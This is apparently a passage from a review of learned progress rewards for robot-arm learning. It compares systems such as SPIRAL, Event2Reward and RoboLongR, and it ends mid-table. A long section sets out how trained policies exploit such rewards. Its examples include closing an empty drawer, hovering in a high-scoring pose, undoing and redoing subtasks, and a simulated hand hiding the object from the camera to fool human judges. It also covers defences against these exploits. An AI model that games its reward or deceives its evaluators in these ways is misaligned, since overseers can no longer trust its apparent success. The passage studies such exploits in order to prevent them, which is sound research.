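
The paper's abstract reports improvements from 58% to 100% on the shorts task and from 50% to 90% on the whiteboard task. The starting figures are for the policy after offline learning, and the shorts started flat. Compared with plain behavior cloning, the improvements are from 8% to 100% and from 20% to 90%.

Offline reinforcement learning and weighted cloning, a simpler method that also uses SARM2's scores, each succeeded in 21 of 44 trials overall. Results clearly improved only when training used new attempts and a reward that included progress. Three rounds with a sparse reward left the total about the same. Chen, Zheng and colleagues interpret the fall from four successes to two on crumpled shorts as harm from the sparse reward, but a difference of two trials could be chance.

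In the offline stage, the success reward alone gave 12 successes out of 44, SARM2's reward alone gave 18, and the two combined gave 21. SARM2's reward alone therefore gives most of the improvement over cloning.

The comparison with Robometer is fairly well matched, since both models learned from the same demonstrations and labelled rollouts, and both loops began with the same policy. SARM2's lead of 38 to 28 would arise by chance about 3% of the time if the trials were independent. However, each loop collected its own rollouts, so an early difference between the policies could have grown over the three rounds.

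Part of SPIRAL's success may come from human preferences in the labels. The cloned policy sometimes held the whiteboard by the lower bar of its stand, so the board tilted with every stroke. The board still got cleaner, but annotators marked these segments as adjustment, and the policy stopped using that grip. Labels based on elapsed time or ink removed wouldn't have discouraged it.

### Event2Reward: the task's own reward plus progress

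RoboLongR and Grana's offline tests replace the task's own reward with progress. Nie and colleagues keep the task's reward and add potential-based shaping, with estimated progress as the potential. Their model, Event2Reward, learns from elapsed time in clean successes and from comparisons between moments around marked events, such as a dropped cup. It doesn't divide a task into subtasks.

Nie and colleagues tested it on four suites of ten simulated tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. For each suite, they trained a general policy on one demonstration per task, then kept it fixed while a small network learned corrections online. Training lasted 200,000 steps, or 1.2 million for the LIBERO-10 suite, where an attempt can last 520 steps. The figures are averages over five training runs per task.

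| Reward | Spatial | Object | Goal | LIBERO-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 36.8% | 47.4% | 66.4% | 26.8% |
| Robo-Dopamine | 36.7% | 57.6% | 64.0% | 31.7% |
| Robometer | 34.0% | 60.6% | 56.4% | 40.9% |
| Event2Reward | 46.9% | 72.2% | 76.3% | 54.6% |

Event2Reward averaged 18 percentage points higher than the sparse reward across the four suites. Robometer and Robo-Dopamine helped on Object and LIBERO-10 but not on Spatial or Goal, where Robometer averaged less than the sparse reward. Adding progress to a reward can therefore slow learning, even in a form that preserves the best policy. Event2Reward and Robometer used the same 200 recordings per suite for adaptation, while Robo-Dopamine used one demonstration per task, as its procedure specifies, so its results are harder to compare.

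#### A test of the labels alone

A smaller experiment on four LIBERO-10 tasks kept the reward model's backbone, starting checkpoint and reinforcement learning method fixed, and varied only what the model learned from after that checkpoint. The first column of results shows average success over all of training, so faster learning raises it.

| Labels for the reward model | During training | At the end |
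|---|---|---|
| No reward model (sparse reward) | 14.9% | 27.1% |
| Elapsed time | 19.6% | 46.1% |
| Elapsed time and comparisons of whole attempts | 19.4% | 46.9% |
| Event comparisons only | 8.3% | 17.9% |
| Elapsed time and event comparisons | 36.7% | 74.7% |

Comparisons of whole attempts added nothing, even though the model picked the successful attempt over the failed one in about 95% of new pairs. Event comparisons came from the same extra recordings and nearly doubled average success during training. The difference is that event labels indicate when progress was lost.

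The model trained only on event comparisons failed for another reason. It ordered moments correctly more often than any other version, but all its scores lay between about 0.001 and 0.005. The changes in progress were so small that the robot learned from little more than the sparse reward. Elapsed time is a flawed label, but training on it kept the scores spread across the scale.

Nie and colleagues trained only one reward model for each kind of label, so the five runs capture variation in policy learning but not in reward model training. The runs varied widely. On one task, the best condition averaged 53% at the end with a standard deviation of 49 percentage points, which means some runs learned the task and others made almost no progress.

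The large collection of labelled events seems to have contributed less than the labels on the target tasks. When Nie and colleagues skipped the stage that used about 67,000 rollouts of other tasks, final success on the Object suite fell by only two to three percentage points.

#### Half an hour on a real robot

Real-robot training lasted 30 minutes per task, including scene resets. Adapting the reward model took ten recordings per task and about one minute of human labelling. On three precise insertions (a plug, a computer memory module and an Ethernet connector), average success was 23.3% with the sparse reward, 37.8% with Robometer and 60.0% with Event2Reward. On three object-handling tasks, where training started from a capable general policy, the averages were 66.7%, 81.7% and 90.0%. Each average covers nine training runs, with 20 trials per run. These are good results for half an hour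 of training, but they are evidence about precision and learning speed more than about long tasks.

### Which change made the difference?

Each system changes several things at once, so a higher success rate doesn't identify the cause.

| Comparison | Held fixed | Changed |
|---|---|---|
| Grana and other rewards, offline | Rollouts, learning method, reward formula | Design and training of the reward model |
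| RoboLongR and ReWiND | Source data, cloned policy, number of attempts | Network, wrong-order examples, correction after failures |
| RoboLongR and subtask prediction | Network, cloned policy, correction after failures | Altered recordings replaced by subtask labels and the penalty |
| SARM2 and Robometer in SPIRAL | Starting policy, labelled rollouts | Network, its size, how it was adapted, later rollouts |
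| Event2Reward's test of labels | Network, starting checkpoint, learning method | Labels |

The evidence is strongest for the labels, because Nie and colleagues changed little else and the improvement was large. RoboLongR's results also support this, since its wrong-order recordings are another way to teach a model to recognize lost or unearned progress.

A good reward model doesn't necessarily need a larger backbone. SARM2 has about 200 million parameters and Robometer about four billion, but policies trained with SARM2 performed better. However, Chen, Zheng and colleagues adapted Robometer by training only a small set of added weights, and full retraining might have narrowed the gap.

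Extra feedback makes some comparisons less fair. RoboLongR corrected its reward with the outcomes of attempts, and SPIRAL's labels included human judgements about style. A sparse reward also uses outcomes, but in both experiments it failed to improve on its starting policy overall, so access to outcomes alone wasn't enough for improvement.

The evidence for subtask structure itself is the weakest. None of these experiments trained policies using the same reward model with and without subtasks. In the closest comparison, a competing method that predicted subtasks did slightly worse than ReWiND, whose reward model has none. But the competing method also had no examples of setbacks or wrong order, so the result is only weak evidence against subtasks. Chen, Zheng and colleagues found that removing SARM2's subtask estimator increased progress error, but they didn't train a policy with the reduced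 model.

### Tasks that remain mostly unsolved

Construction is still difficult. RoboLongR's success rates on the four simulated stacking and building tasks ranged from 23% to 32%, and its real arm built the arch in four of ten trials. Tasks with many objects are also hard. The cloned policies never set up a chessboard, set a table or completed a puzzle, and RoboLongR averaged only 25.9% on the group that contains those tasks.

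Chen, Zheng and colleagues report that the score from their reward model, SARM2, stays flat or becomes noisy while the robot flattens crumpled shorts, because the model can't reliably detect whether a single tug has made them flatter. The robot therefore gets little guidance in the part of the task where it needs the most practice. The researchers suggest that such tasks may still require many high-quality demonstrations.

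For assemblies with nine or more subtasks, these experiments offer no reinforcement learning results at all. The best results there come from weighted cloning.

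## How can a policy exploit a progress reward?

A policy exploits a reward when it earns a high reward without doing the intended task. For example, if the task is to store an object in a drawer and the reward model scores the task as nearly finished when the drawer is closed and empty, a robot can earn most of the reward without touching the object. The fault is in the reward, since the training algorithm is working correctly when it makes high-reward behaviour more common.

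*Defining and characterizing reward hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formalises this problem by comparing the reward used in training, called the proxy, with the true reward. The proxy is hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy return while lowering the true return. For example, a progress reward is hackable if it gives a higher return to a policy that always closes an empty drawer than to one that stores the object in half its attempts and drops it in the rest. Skalse and colleagues prove that when all randomised policies are allowed, a proxy that isn't constant is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does. Adding potential-based shaping to the true reward preserves that ranking because it shifts every policy's return by the same amount, but a learned progress score used alone will almost never match it.

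*The effects of reward misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) found that in simulated problems such as traffic control, more capable agents often scored higher on a flawed reward and lower on the true one, sometimes after an abrupt change in behaviour. None of the problems involved a robot arm, but the result suggests that a reward that works for a weak policy may fail for a stronger one.

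### Why training finds a score's errors

Suppose a robot tries 100 behaviours that all bring it exactly halfway through a task, and the reward model's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The average estimate will be about 0.5, but the highest will be about 0.75. With 10,000 behaviours, the highest will be about 0.89. Training favours the behaviours with the highest estimates, so it selects those the model overrates most, and the overestimate grows as the robot tries more behaviours.

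Such errors barely change the results of ordinary accuracy tests. If a model overrates one frame in 1,000 by 0.9, its mean squared error rises by only 0.0008. But online training can make those rare frames common.

Researchers have stronger evidence of an exploit when they train a policy on the reward and see the unwanted behaviour appear or spread. They can also give the reward model a recorded failure and find that the model scores the failure too highly. This evidence is weaker because a policy may never learn to exploit the error.

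### Closing an empty drawer

A policy can earn reward while skipping a prerequisite because the last step of a task often looks the same whether or not the earlier steps succeeded. The shortcut can even earn more than completing the task if success ends the attempt and stops the reward. Suppose the reward at each step is the progress score itself, an attempt ends on success or after 500 steps, and the discount factor is 0.99. A robot that closes the empty drawer at step 50 and then receives 0.9 per step until time runs out collects a discounted total of about 54. A robot that stores the object properly by step 80 collects about 15 if its score rises with the square of elapsed time, as in RoboLongR's first round of training.

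Chen, Cao and colleagues, who built the reward model RoboLongR, tested it and another reward model, ReWiND, for this weakness on real-robot failures that neither had seen in training. ReWiND gave substantial rewards to both valid and failed executions. RoboLongR separated them more clearly for drawer storage, cup stacking and arch building. On board wiping, RoboLongR's score for the failed attempt rose slightly near the end, when the scene resembled a clean board, but stayed below its score for the valid one.

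These illustrations come from individual recordings, not from policies that learned the exploit. ReWiND's policy failed eight of ten drawer trials, but the typical failures that Chen, Cao and colleagues list for their real-robot trials are missed grasps, early releases, collisions and inaccurate placements, not closing an empty drawer.

#### The reordering test

A larger test, whose main result is given above, used 180 correct demonstrations, ten for each of the 18 simulated evaluation tasks. Chen, Cao and colleagues made a copy of each demonstration with whole segments swapped, so that it contained the same images in a different order. They averaged the model's score over each recording and checked whether the correct version scored higher. They also made copies in which part of the video played backwards, and copies in which one segment came from another successful demonstration, so the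 order was still correct but the video had a visible join.

| Measure | ReWiND | RoboLongR |
|---|---|---|
| Correct version scored above reordered version | 55.0% | 90.0% |
| Average gap between correct and reordered | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Average gap between correct and partly reversed | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Average gap between correct and spliced | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Mean squared error on correct recordings | 0.021 | 0.023 |

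ReWiND ranked 99 of the 180 pairs correctly. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in ten, so there's little evidence that ReWiND detected the order. It did detect reversed motion, which it had seen in training. The ordinary error didn't reveal this difference because it is measured only on correct recordings, where ignoring order doesn't increase a model's error.

RoboLongR's gap of 0.40 between average scores for correct and reordered recordings is close to the largest possible. Perfect scores would average about one third over a correct recording, and with an error of 0.023, the model's average could be at most 0.15 higher. The reordered recordings must therefore have averaged less than 0.1. The model gave almost no credit once the order was wrong, even for any work the robot then did properly.

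The test favours RoboLongR in one respect, because the model had trained on recordings with swapped segments and some of the test swaps were of the same kind. The small gap for spliced recordings suggests that the model wasn't simply reacting to cuts in the video. However, it had also trained on splices labelled as correct, and the joins in the two kinds of recording weren't exactly alike. Success on artificial swaps is therefore weaker evidence than success on mistakes a policy makes by itself.

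### RoboLongR's three defences

Chen, Cao and colleagues combined shuffled training recordings, memory of earlier steps and correction after failures. They then removed one component at a time and retrained policies on the 18 tasks.

| Version | Average success |
|---|---|
| Full system | 31.8% |
| Without shuffled recordings | 24.3% |
| Without recurrent memory | 28.9% |
| Without correction after failures | 28.4% |

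The table gives the success rates of the trained policies, so it doesn't show how often any version exploited its reward. A defence could raise success by guiding the policy better, even if the policy never attempted a shortcut. The drops of about three percentage points for memory and correction could be partly noise.

**Shuffled recordings** teach the model to give zero progress from the first segment that appears out of place. But some tasks, such as setting a table, can be done in several orders, so a shuffled recording may show valid work that training still labels as zero progress. The shuffled examples also never restore credit after a mistake, even though a robot that closes the drawer too early, reopens it and then stores the object has completed the task. Chen, Cao and colleagues acknowledge both problems. Penalising valid orders may be one reason why RoboLongR's lead over ReWiND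 was smaller on tasks with a flexible order.

Memory preserves evidence that has left the camera's view. RoboLongR's transformer processes the last 100 frames, or ten seconds on the real arm, and a recurrent module (a network that keeps a running summary) carries information from further back. But the policy receives only current observations, so it may receive different rewards for two identical views of a closed drawer without being able to distinguish the two situations.

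**Correction** starts by flagging any attempt that fails even though its progress score rose above 0.65 at some point. After three flagged attempts in a row on the same task, one training step pushes the reward model's scores for all three towards zero. The reward stays fixed while the policy learns from a batch of attempts, so the correction affects only later batches.

This method responds faster to exploits that the policy uses more often. If each attempt has a 90% chance of being a high-scoring failure, three in a row take about four attempts on average. At 50% they take 14 attempts, and at 10% they take 1,110. The real arm had only 120 training attempts per task. Failures that score below the threshold are never corrected.

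A near miss can also trigger correction, even when the policy isn't exploiting the reward. If a robot opens the drawer, places the object inside and then jams the drawer at the last moment three times in a row, the system lowers the scores for the opening and the placement as well, because the final result doesn't indicate which step failed. Chen, Cao and colleagues warn that correcting whole attempts can suppress valid progress and make the reward drift.

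### Staying in a high-scoring pose

A robot may also reach a high-scoring state and stop there. Tan and colleagues' stalled robots, described earlier, are the clearest case from trained policies, though they may have stopped because finishing was risky.

*Dejavu* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) warns of a more active version, in which the robot can find a pose that matches a past recording and then keep "vibrating in place". The system keeps a robot policy fixed and trains a small network to correct its actions. At each step, it retrieves a similar moment from past recordings and rewards the robot if its next camera image resembles what happened next in that recording. This reward measures visual similarity, not subtask progress, but any reward for being in a good-looking state has the same weakness.

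Their remedy gives little weight to similarity itself and much more to improvement:

reward = 0.1a + 20[p]₊ + 0.3(1 − s) − 20asn − 0.01

Here a is the similarity of the new image to the retrieved one, and p is the increase in a since the previous step. The term [p]₊ equals p when p is positive and zero otherwise. The variable s is the similarity between the robot's own successive images, and n is the amount by which p falls below 0.005, or zero if it doesn't. The final 0.01 is a time penalty.

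Suppose the robot hovers with a = 0.95, s = 0.99 and no improvement. A reward for similarity alone would give it 0.95 at every step. The full formula gives 0.095 + 0 + 0.003 − 0.094 − 0.01, or about −0.006, which is a small penalty for hovering.

In simulations by Wu, Ji and colleagues, removing the anti-idling terms barely changed average success, which went from 86.5% to 86.2%, but successful attempts took about 6% longer, at 167.4 steps instead of 158.2. They didn't measure how often robots vibrated in place. The term that rewards improvement may already have prevented worse behaviour, and making small corrections to a competent policy leaves less room for exploitation than training one from scratch.

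Penalising stillness causes problems in tasks that require the robot to wait or hold steady, for example while a liquid drains or another arm moves. Wu, Ji and colleagues tuned the weights by hand, increasing the anti-idling penalty when the robot idled and the motion reward when it moved without approaching the target. A new task may need different weights.

### Undoing and redoing a subtask

If a reward credits every gain in progress but doesn't fully penalize losses, a policy can collect more reward by undoing and repeating a subtask. A robot could open the drawer, close it and open it again, earning credit for each opening. The classic example from a trained policy is the bicycle that circled its starting point. None of the robot-arm experiments discussed here reported a policy that learned to do this with a subtask reward.

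A policy can still exploit the formula in *Dejavu* to some extent. Suppose the reference image stays the same while a robot moves forwards, raising its image's similarity to the reference from 0.93 to 0.95, and then returns to where it was. The robot's successive images have a similarity of 0.98 to each other.

| Step | Reward |
|---|---|
| Forwards | +0.49 |
| Back again | −0.37 |
| Round trip | +0.12 |

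The anti-idling penalty for retreating is too small to cancel the gain, so moving back and forth would yield more reward than hovering. This is calculated from the published weights rather than observed, and the cycle might not last because the system retrieves a new reference at each step.

Potential-based shaping removes the gain from repeatedly undoing and redoing a subtask by penalizing lost progress as well as rewarding new progress. Rewarding the plain change in progress also penalizes losses, but it can discourage a necessary setback, such as undoing a bad fold. A designer could instead reward each subtask only the first time the robot completes it. That stops the cycle but requires a memory of what the robot has done, and it does not reward repairing something that later comes undone.

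Tasks that require repetition make the problem harder. In *Robo-Dopamine 2.0*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) had a real robot arm fit a block with four holes onto four pegs, four times in succession. Images from the first insertion look much like those from the fourth, although the robot has made far less progress by the first. Their reward model can receive frames from earlier in the attempt as well as the two moments it has to compare. Without this history, its progress estimates jumped up and down as similar scenes recurred.

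Policies trained with the version of the progress model that lacked history completed 46 of 80 insertions, and adding history raised this to 67. The number of trials in which all four insertions succeeded rose from seven to 13 out of 20. A policy trained without a progress model, rewarded only after each insertion, completed 48 of 80 after 300 training attempts instead of 200. Xu, Jin and colleagues trained each version once, so part of the difference could be luck. Their results support using memory to track repeated subtasks, but don't show that any policy was repeating subtasks to collect extra reward.

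### States that only look right

*Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017) describes an early case of a trained policy exploiting its reward. Popov, Heess and colleagues trained a simulated arm to stack one toy brick on another. Part of the hand-written reward depended on the height of the brick's underside. The arm learned to flip the brick over, so the sensor reading correctly showed a higher underside even though the arm had not lifted the brick.

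A policy can exploit a reward learned from human judgments by fooling the judges. OpenAI described an example in its 2017 announcement of *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Christiano, Leike and colleagues. People watched pairs of short clips and chose the better one, and a reward model was trained on their choices. A simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. Because the judges were mistaken, even a model that predicted their choices perfectly would have given the same bad reward. The developers added visual cues to make depth easier to judge.

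Modern progress models can fail in a similar way when a policy reaches situations missing from their training data, where Tan and colleagues warn of spurious high scores. Researchers have proposed both training the model to recognise specific misleading states and giving its estimates less weight.

#### Negative scores for invalid states

Xu, Jin and colleagues use an image-editing model to insert mistakes into frames from successful recordings. The edited images show the robot holding the wrong object, closing its gripper on nothing, failing to let go, or working with a substitute for the intended object. An original frame 60% of the way through a recording is labeled 0.6, and its edited version is labeled −0.6. A mistake near the end of a task therefore gets a lower score than the same kind of mistake near the beginning. They describe the negative number as a training target, not a probability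 of failure.

Other edits change the background, partly hide the scene, add irrelevant objects or recolour them. Images edited in these ways keep their positive scores, so that the model doesn't learn to treat anything unusual as a failure.

The reward for reinforcement learning is the task's own reward plus potential-based shaping. Without discounting, moving from a valid state with a potential of 0.58 to an empty grasp at −0.60 gives a shaping term of −1.18. Recovering to 0.60 adds 1.20, so a robot that fixes its mistake isn't permanently penalized.

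On three simulated tasks, average success was 72.2% with neither history nor invalid-state training, 75.1% with history, 80.6% with invalid-state training and 86.8% with both. On the real insertions, invalid-state training added only four successes, whether or not the model had history. Invalid-state training seems to help most when failure means holding the wrong thing or nothing, and history when correct states recur. Each figure comes from a single training run. The policies also received a reward for actual success throughout, so the improvements reflect better guidance more than resistance to exploitation.

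This approach is limited because someone has to anticipate each kind of false state. Xu, Jin and colleagues use no negative edits for opening, closing, pushing or switching, so their list doesn't include closing an empty drawer. Detecting that case would depend on the model's use of history.

Negative examples may also make a model penalize harmless changes. Without history, the new model ordered frames with harmless edits less reliably than an earlier model did, with a rank correlation of 0.906 against 0.939. Adding history raised the new model's correlation to 0.958. The two models use different base networks, though, so the negative examples may not have caused the lower score.

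#### Trusting uncertain scores less

*RARM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes the second approach, described in its title as "confidence-gated" progress reward modelling. Gating means an estimate's influence on the reward depends on the model's confidence in it. Chen, Cao and colleagues cite it as a way to address the unreliable estimates that appear when a policy changes during training.

Tan and colleagues describe an optional check of the same general kind for the first Robo-Dopamine. They observed that two of the three estimates their model averages, the comparisons with the start and with the goal, tend to disagree in unfamiliar situations. The check works in three steps:

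1. Divide the difference between the estimates by their average, giving a discrepancy d.
2. Calculate a weight w = exp(−αd²), where α sets how severely to treat disagreement.
3. Multiply the proposed update to the progress estimate by w, so that the old estimate stays almost unchanged when w is near zero.

Suppose the comparison with the start gives 0.9 and the comparison with the goal gives 0.3. The average is 0.6 and the discrepancy is 1. With α set to 5 for illustration, the weight is about 0.007, so the suspicious score has almost no effect.

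Estimates of 0.15 and 0.05 get the same weight, because their difference also equals their average. Tan and colleagues chose this deliberately because they thought precise guidance matters most at the beginning. But the system may ignore a robot's first real progress in an unfamiliar setting. The check also fails when both comparisons are wrong in the same direction. If each gives 0.9 for a false state, the discrepancy is zero and the system accepts the score in full. Tan and colleagues' main ablations test other parts of their system, so they don't show how much this check helps.

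### What a verified success reward would fix

A verified success reward comes from a source that the progress model can't influence, such as the simulator's record of where the object is. If this were the only reward, the robot would earn nothing for an empty drawer, a motionless pose, a repeated subtask or a convincing appearance, which would remove all four exploits. But the robot would again have to learn from rare successes.

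Combining verified success with potential-based shaping provides intermediate feedback without making any of these exploits the best policy, provided the shaping meets the theorem's conditions. Closing the empty drawer might earn a positive reward at that moment, but the shaping terms cancel over the whole attempt and no success reward follows. A policy can still try the shortcut for a while before training corrects it.

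Adding a success reward to the progress score is less reliable. In the earlier example, where closing an empty drawer collected 54 and storing the object collected 15, a success reward at step 80 would have to exceed about 86 to make storing the object the better choice. The required size depends on the time limit, the discount factor and how much the model overrates the false state. Chen, Cao and colleagues used the verified result of each attempt to end successful attempts, pace the training schedule and trigger corrections, but gave no bonus for success. They state that correction doesn't remove the incentive to prolong a high-scoring, unfinished attempt.

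A fixed success reward also can't offset the credit a policy gets from repeatedly undoing and redoing a subtask if the attempt has no time limit and rewards aren't discounted, because that credit grows without bound. The solution is to subtract enough reward for lost progress that the cycle yields no net gain.

The remaining exploits target the verification. For example, a false progress estimate of 0.95 triggers Tan and colleagues' automatic success signal. *Dejavu* stores an attempt as a successful example if its last image is similar enough to the goal, but a false state could also pass this test. Wu, Ji and colleagues call this similarity threshold a limitation and suggest a learned success detector, though learned detectors also make errors. A hand in front of the object can mislead a person watching through one camera. A force sensor inside the box, like the one in Riedmiller and colleagues'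 block task, doesn't depend on the camera angle, but it could still register success if the robot put in the wrong block.

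## How can a progress reward mislead a learner that is not exploiting it?

A progress reward can teach a robot the wrong behaviour even if the robot never finds a loophole. A policy trained by behaviour cloning only copies recorded actions, so it can't search for errors in the score, but a wrong score can still make it copy the wrong actions. In reinforcement learning, a wrong score can turn a robot away from good behaviour before it has tried that behaviour often enough to learn how well it works. Several experiments have found harm from reward models that misjudge what the cameras show. Harm from badly divided tasks and short-sighted scores follows from the formulas, but there is little direct evidence of how often it occurs.

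### Valid work in an unexpected order

Suppose a user's list for setting a table is plate, fork, cup, and the robot places the fork first, then the cup, then the plate. Cao and colleagues train their Grana model to give zero progress to any subtask that comes after the unfinished one on the list. A model that followed this rule perfectly would produce these scores:

| Moment | Items in place | Whole-task progress |
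|---|---|---|
| Fork placed | 1 of 3 | 0 |
| Cup placed | 2 of 3 | 0 |
| Plate placed | 3 of 3 | 1 |

All the credit arrives with the last item, so the reward guides the robot little better than a sparse one. In weighted cloning, the fork and cup placements would get less weight than the plate placement, however well the operator performed them. These problems arise because the list specifies a procedure when the user wants an outcome.

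For recordings, giving Grana a different list solves the problem, because someone can check which order the operator used and list the subtasks in that order. A robot that practises by itself may choose an order that nobody anticipated, and six items allow 720 orders. Scoring each attempt against many orders and keeping the highest result would avoid the penalty, but it would favour whichever order the model most overestimates.

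RoboLongR doesn't need a list, but its training on shuffled recordings can have the same effect. Chen, Cao and colleagues acknowledge that this training can penalise valid orders and recoveries. Suppose a demonstration shows a fork, plate and cup being placed in that order, and its shuffled copy shows the fork, cup and plate. Training sets the copy's score to zero from the cup onwards. Another demonstration may show a person setting the table in exactly that second order and receive full credit. The network then receives contradictory labels for similar videos and will tend to predict a score in between.

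RoboLongR beat ReWiND even on the tasks with a flexible order, though by less than on the others, so the policy results don't suggest that shuffling did more harm than good.

The reordering test, in which RoboLongR scored the original above the shuffled copy in 90% of pairs, is therefore harder to interpret. Half of its 180 pairs came from flexible-order tasks. Even if all 18 of the model's errors fell in that half, it still scored the shuffled copy lower in 72 of those 90 pairs, and each of these counted as correct. Some of the swaps were probably impossible in practice, such as releasing an object before grasping it. Others may have been valid ways to set a table, and the published figures don't separate the two.

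Chen, Cao and colleagues listed the prerequisites for the steps in each evaluation task. For putting shoes in a box, for example, the lid must be open before either shoe goes in, but the shoes can go in either order. They used these lists to group the tasks, not to train the reward model. Shuffling segments only into orders that break a prerequisite would avoid treating valid orders as wrong, but someone would have to write a list for each of the 88 training tasks.

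This problem is easy to miss in testing. Zhang and colleagues note that many benchmarks contain only smooth, successful demonstrations, while real policies fail, retry and complete subtasks in unusual orders.

### Equal credit for unequal steps

Equal shares can make an unsuccessful policy look better than a successful one. Suppose a task has two easy subtasks followed by a hard one. Policy A always completes the first two and never the third. Policy B completes all three in half its attempts and fails at the first subtask in the rest. If the reward is the undiscounted change in progress, the average returns are:

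| | Success rate | Return with equal shares | Return with shares of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0% | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Policy B | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Giving the hard subtask a larger share fixes the ranking here, but the designer has to know in advance which subtask is hard. A success reward with potential-based shaping ranks policy B first under any shares, because the shaping terms cancel.

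In weighted cloning, giving each subtask an equal share of progress favours quick subtasks. Under Grana's thresholds for human actions, an easy placement that takes eight seconds gets full weight, while a flawless screw insertion that takes 30 seconds gets half. The placement then accounts for 35% of the training weight on these two subtasks, compared with 21% if every timestep had equal weight. The policy therefore spends relatively less of its training on the screw insertion, which needs it more.

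SARM bases each subtask's share of progress on its average duration. This largely removes the bias, because progress then rises at about the same average pace in every subtask. Weighting with Grana's scores beat equal weights in all four assembly comparisons, so any bias towards easy steps didn't cancel the benefit. But those experiments used only equal shares, so it is unknown whether SARM's shares would improve Grana's policies.

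### Progress now, trouble later

A robot can grasp a screw quickly but at an angle that makes insertion difficult. Suppose a quick grasp takes two seconds and leads to a successful insertion 20% of the time, while a careful grasp takes four seconds and leads to one 90% of the time. If grasping and inserting each count as half the task, either grasp adds 0.5 to progress, and a weight based on the rate of progress favours the quick one because it takes half the time. But the careful grasp is better once insertion is included, with expected final progress of 0.95 compared with 0.60 for the quick grasp. This example is plausible, but no experiment discussed here has documented it.

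The opposite error is to reject an action that lowers the score but makes success possible. In the earlier example of a badly folded T-shirt, reopening the fold lowers progress from 0.8 to 0.5 before a better fold raises it to 1. SARM's weighting rule discards the reopening and keeps the new fold, so the policy learns to fold an open shirt but not to reopen a badly folded one.

A value estimate can keep the reopening, because it includes the progress that follows. In Cao and colleagues' offline reinforcement learning, the advantage is Q − V, the expected return after a particular run of actions minus the value of the state itself. Suppose half the recorded operators leave the bad fold alone and half reopen it and finish. If V is the average of the two outcomes and there is no discounting, the figures are:

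| Action | Change now | Change later | Q | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the bad fold | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Reopen it | −0.3 | +0.5 | +0.2 | +0.1 |

Discounting can undo this. At Cao and colleagues' discount factor of 0.997, reopening a bad fold no longer raises the return if the gain comes more than about 170 steps later, which is just under six seconds at 30 steps per second. Many repairs take longer than that. A separate reward for success would help, as would a value function like RECAP's, which predicts the number of steps remaining. A badly folded shirt may need more steps to finish than an open one, so reopening the fold would immediately count as an improvement.

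Value estimates also need recordings in which someone made the repair and went on to succeed, and they are hard to learn from a few dozen attempts. In the SPIRAL experiments, offline reinforcement learning with SARM2's scores did no better overall than weighted cloning with the same model. On crumpled shorts, where corrections should matter most, it succeeded four times and weighted cloning five. Looking ahead is better in theory but has not yet shown a clear advantage in practice.

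The cloning results also do not show how many useful corrections the weights removed. SARM's weights greatly improved T-shirt folding overall, while SARM2's weights did worse than equal weights by one trial on the aeroplane task. Either result could combine a gain from dropping real mistakes with a loss from dropping necessary setbacks.

### False positives and false negatives

A reward model gives a false positive when it rewards behaviour that doesn't fulfil the instruction, and a false negative when it withholds reward from behaviour that does. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* that false positives do more harm. Their experiments used computer games and grid worlds, with older VLMs that score how closely images or video match a written instruction.

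Huang and colleagues compare the model's estimate of a state's value with the state's optimal value. After a false negative, the learner misses a hint, but the task's own reward still favours the right behaviour. After a false positive, the learner moves towards a state that is further from the goal than it appears, and must later go back to complete the step it skipped. They build on an earlier theorem that divides a policy's shortfall into two parts, one due to imperfect training and one due to errors in the estimates. They show that the upper bound on the second part is lower when the estimates never exceed the optimal values, a condition that a single overestimate can break. Because an upper bound only limits the worst case, this doesn't establish that a false positive always does more harm than a false negative.

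The game results are evidence that a wrong reward can be worse than no reward. In this table, higher scores are better, and each game has its own scale.

| Reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward alone | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Task reward and a bonus for novelty | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Task reward and VLM score of the current frame | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
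| The same with the proposed remedy | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |

Adding the VLM score halved the result in Minigrid and nearly halved it in Crafter. In Montezuma's Revenge, the model rewarded the character for falling off cliffs. The similarity scores also stayed high when Huang and colleagues reversed the order of two steps, removed one of them or negated the instruction.

One experiment compared missed rewards with false ones, using artificial rewards built from the games' records. One version failed to reward some percentage of the subgoals. The other rewarded every subgoal but also gave a one-time reward of 0.1 at the same percentage of locations on the map. The second version harmed learning more. The comparison was uneven, though, because a map has many more locations than subgoals. With ten subgoals worth 1 point each and 1,000 locations, an error rate of 20% would remove 2 points of correct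 reward in the first version and add 20 points of false reward in the second.

The conclusion can be reconciled with Wiewiora's warning that starting values set too low can make a search extremely slow, because exploration depends on how the values of different states compare. If every unexplored state looks promising, the learner tries them all and corrects its estimates, but a false positive makes only some states look promising, often the wrong ones. Huang and colleagues caution that their very sparse tasks may exaggerate the harm, and that rewarding partly correct behaviour can help exploration.

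The proposed remedy, BiMI, gives a reward only once per instruction, when the VLM's score passes a threshold set from known correct examples. It then subtracts the share of recent steps at which the VLM classified that instruction as fulfilled. If that share is 30%, the reward is 0.7, so an instruction that the VLM classifies as fulfilled at almost every step yields almost no reward. BiMI tripled the Minigrid score but lowered the Crafter score further. A strict threshold also creates false negatives and removes the gradual feedback that makes progress rewards attractive for long tasks.

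#### The same errors on robot arms

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *FuRL*, found a similar problem with a simulated arm that had to open a door. The VLM reward led the gripper to move to where it would be after opening the door, without touching the handle. It got stuck there and never produced a successful attempt to learn from. To fix this, they alternate control of the arm between this policy and a second one, trained only on the sparse reward, until the two have collected enough successes. They then use those successes to train small additions to the VLM, so that it scores successful attempts above failed ones and later moments in a success above earlier ones.

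Newer models, which judge whole videos, still make such errors. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, had 22 models released up to December 2025 score robot videos from 1 (no success) to 5 (every requirement met). They describe three mistakes by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model trained on robotics data:

| Instruction | What happened | Score |
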